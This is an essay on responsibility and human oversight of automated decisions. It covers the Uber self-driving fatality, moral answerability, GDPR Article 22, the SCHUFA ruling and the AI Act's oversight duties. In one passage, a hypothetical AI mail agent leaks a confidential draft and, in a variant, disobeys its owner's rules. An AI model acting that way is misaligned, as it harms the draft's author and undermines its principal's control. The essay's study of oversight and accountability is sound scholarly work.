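The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough to stop. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks, although its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators occasionally met people crossing mid-block. The software detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, so that it would not react to false alarms and the operator could take over. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the car's radar might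 have interfered with the test equipment. In a later track test, a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Vasquez looked down for nearly a third of the trip, including about five of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming a video throughout. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. But Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier. Its supervisors also rarely looked at the in-car recordings, which could have shown them that operators were using their phones.

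Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge the company. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the judge. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between the two accounts.

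Elish's idea fits the outcome well. The state punished only Vasquez, who had the least say over how Uber ran its tests, and the local police chief had suggested within days that the company was probably not at fault. The idea fits Vasquez's conduct less well, because Elish defines a moral crumple zone by misplaced responsibility, and an operator who watches a video instead of the road deserves some of the blame. The investigators also published Uber's failures in detail, so blaming the operator did not shield the company from criticism.

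The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that people are very poor at monitoring machines for failures. That weakness is a better excuse for a mind that wanders, as anyone's might after a car has driven itself without trouble for 19 minutes, than for choosing to play a television show for the whole trip. Uber's rules also forbade using a phone. If Vasquez was instead reading work messages, and Uber expected its operators to keep up with them while driving, much of the blame moves to Uber.

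When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second operator back in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed cameras that alerted the operator and a supervisor if the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber could have taken these ordinary precautions earlier. Blaming Vasquez seems fair if the prosecutors were right about the video, but it was unfair that nobody who had decided to do without the precautions faced a charge.

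### Blame, liability and the duty to explain

Blame is fair when a person could reasonably have done better with the time, information and power she had. One test is to imagine a careful, well-trained person in the same seat. The supervisor is at fault if most such people would have prevented the harm, but if most would have missed it too, the fault lies mainly in the job. A benefits clerk with one minute for each file deserves no blame for missing an error that takes ten minutes to find, but he deserves some if the letter he approves plainly has the wrong name. If he has warned his manager that a minute is too short and she tells him to carry on, most of the blame for later errors is hers.

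Liability, the legal obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty, often falls on someone other than the supervisor. Employers commonly have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of her death. The company never faced a criminal charge, and only the operator got a criminal record.

A person can also owe an explanation without deserving blame or owing money. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, an idea one of them had developed earlier. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver told the parents it was bad luck and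 had nothing to do with him, he would show them a kind of contempt. They are entitled to ask what happened and what care he took, and he has to answer, even if only briefly. This differs from strict liability in law, where proof of care makes no difference. The driver can clear himself of blame by showing that he was careful, but he still owes the parents an answer.

Kiener supports this by arguing that our reasons for doing something persist when we fail to do it. If a parent has good reason to take the children to the beach today but cannot, the parent still has reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or apologizing. Likewise, the driver still has his reasons for protecting pedestrians after he has failed to protect one, and explaining himself is part of the next best thing. Kiener presents this as the best account of such cases, not as a proof.

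Baum and colleagues apply the idea to the head of a research group whose AI agent handles her mail. Suppose she writes sensible rules for the agent and checks its work, but it leaks a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Although she has done nothing wrong, she still owes the draft's author an answer and cannot simply say that the software did it. If the agent also failed to follow her rules, she and its maker each owe a full answer.

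The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that she has nothing to answer for. In his view, people are answerable for what reflects their judgement, provided they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did. She could not have foreseen the leak, so she had no such opportunity, and she has no reason to change how she makes decisions. Baum and colleagues reply that she had that opportunity earlier, when she took precautions against leaks in general.

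The reply works for her because she wrote the agent's rules. It works less well for a supervisor who had no say in the precautions. The only precaution Vasquez could take was to watch the road, while Uber could have taken a dozen. By this reasoning, the people who set up the system should have to answer first, which would be the reverse of a moral crumple zone. Kiener suggests something close to this, that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first. But he also holds that even a tiny contribution makes a person answerable, and a company could use that claim to leave all the explaining to its operator.

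Explanations are also hard to get from people who fear punishment. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records suggest that she had not. The NTSB assigns no blame, and American law makes honest answers a little easier by keeping the agency's reports out of civil lawsuits for damages.

### A human somewhere in the decision

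Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view, and contest the decision.

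An organization can avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. European regulators have tried to prevent this by insisting that the employee have the authority and competence to change the decision. Green (2021) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that some official guidance also treats a decision as automated if people agree with the computer's output too often. This is a poor test by itself, because a conscientious clerk will agree with a very accurate computer's output nearly every time.

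The EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after seeing her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the number. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details as a trade secret. It argued that only the lender had made a decision. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it.

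Under this ruling, Article 22 still covers a lending decision if the loan officer nearly always follows the score. The ruling also places duties on the company that calculates the score, not just on the person who deals with the customer. It does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on the score for Article 22 to apply, so lenders and agencies can still dispute whether it covers a case where the loan officer rejects one score in ten. Earlier in 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam had reached a similar result about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its employees reviewed such cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

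### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about what the human must be able to do. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess claims to public benefits. The companies that develop these systems, called providers, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The table compares the overseer's abilities under Article 14 with the position of the benefits clerk.

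| What the overseer must be able to do | The clerk's position |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies | He sees one file at a time, so he misses patterns |
| Remain aware of automation bias | He can know about it and still defer |
| Interpret the output correctly | He gets a decision without reasons |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He may, but his manager queries every departure |
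| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Only his superiors can stop it |

A better computer would help the clerk with the first and third of these, but his other difficulties come mostly from his employer. Article 26 therefore requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A department that punished its clerks for overriding the computer would probably breach it. But neither article sets a minimum time for each case, so allowing one minute per file is not plainly unlawful.

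These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but its provision on automation bias requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. This is a weak remedy, because the bias persists even after training. The legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argued in 2025 that the Act puts too much of this duty on providers, since the bias also depends on how and where people use the system. They suggested that technical standards should refer to current research on the bias and hold both providers and users accountable.

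Baum and Laux compare Articles 22 and 14 to show that a person can be in the loop and still provide no oversight. Under the wording of Article 22, a clerk's routine click on "approve" might be enough to take a decision outside the article, but it would not satisfy Article 14, which requires effective oversight. A well-placed person on the loop may therefore protect people better than a clerk in the loop who approves everything. After the SCHUFA ruling, the contrast is less sharp than the wording suggests, because token human involvement no longer guarantees that a decision falls outside Article 22.

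When the only available overseer is the person who already approves the files, Baum and Laux recommend layers of oversight, in which somebody who does not approve individual files looks for patterns across them and somebody else checks that the office follows the law. That would ease the clerk's first difficulty. Baum and Laux admit that a threshold for effective oversight is hard to set, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough".

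### Green's case against oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and doubts that better wording can fix them. He argues that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that most people lack. In London, police who checked the matches of a live facial-recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they frequently do so to detain defendants whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output don't reliably help, because they can make people trust a wrong answer more.

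Green's more original claim is that oversight rules do harm by making bad systems acceptable. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but when people objected, it called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that a human would review. An agency that argues this way can credit the algorithm for successes and blame its staff for failures.

Green's best-known example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is pointless if it can only support sentences that judges would have reached anyway. But a score may change nothing in one case and still be useful in others. He is right, though,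 that the court relied on judges to limit the influence of a number they had already seen, which people find very hard.

In Detroit, police arrested a black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the police disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong about 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the software's suppliers more responsible than the investigators, because they chose to put such a system into use. As in Tempe, the people at the bottom had also made a real mistake, since a match from such an unreliable system does not justify an arrest.

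Green concludes that if officials trust an algorithm only when people correct it often, they should improve it or stop using it. He wants institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions, with evidence that it improves those decisions and that people can supervise it as planned. The agency would then publish the justification and wait for democratic review and approval. The benefits department would have to show that clerks with one minute for each file catch a useful share of the computer's errors. If they did not, it would have to change the job or give up the plan before sending any letters.

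### Replies from defenders of the overseer

Review before use has limits too. The evidence behind an approval can go out of date, as when a hospital buys a new scanner, and the person supervising the system may be the first to notice. Voters and their representatives can approve a harmful system because it is popular or because the people it harms are unpopular.

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, defend individual oversight, though not in reply to Green. They describe it as an ability that schools, professional training and lifelong learning can develop, and that includes the habit of pausing to question what a system is for. They argue that good judgement carries over from one technology to the next, while rules and audits need constant revision. The paper does not test this claim, and better judgement would not give a clerk more time or authority.

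A more convincing defence of human oversight is that, where it has failed, many overseers had too little time, practice or information. The radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial had all three and did well. Green himself cites a success in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of the errors of an algorithm that scores reports of neglect. The evidence therefore shows that oversight can work, but that an agency cannot assume it will. Green could accept this, since his proposal permits human oversight wherever evidence supports it.

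The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do until the evidence is available. Green would keep the system out of use. Laux proposed in 2024 to build distrust of overseers into the institutions around them, for instance by making overseers justify their decisions and letting others challenge them. Detroit has adopted a compromise. Under a 2024 legal settlement, its police may no longer arrest anyone based on a facial-recognition match alone. Detectives still use their judgement, but the city no longer relies on it to prevent this most obvious mistake.

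### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Article 14 does not apply yet, so nobody can measure how well organizations comply with it. The closest evidence comes from a large experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025. In it, 1,400 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the system.

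These results support Green's main point, because the participants were the kind of people an employer would appoint as overseers. Their choices were less biased when the AI was fair, so improving the system reduced bias when supervising it had not. But they were deciding in an experiment, without the training and authority that Article 26 would require, so overseers who have both may do somewhat better.

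Regulators will also need a way to tell whether oversight works. Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum argued in 2025 that regulators have to choose between checklists, which are simple but may prove little, and tests with real overseers, which are expensive and have to fit each workplace. A checklist would record that the benefits clerk has an override button and has taken a course on automation bias, while a test would measure how many planted errors he catches at one minute a file. Article 14 does not expressly require such a test.
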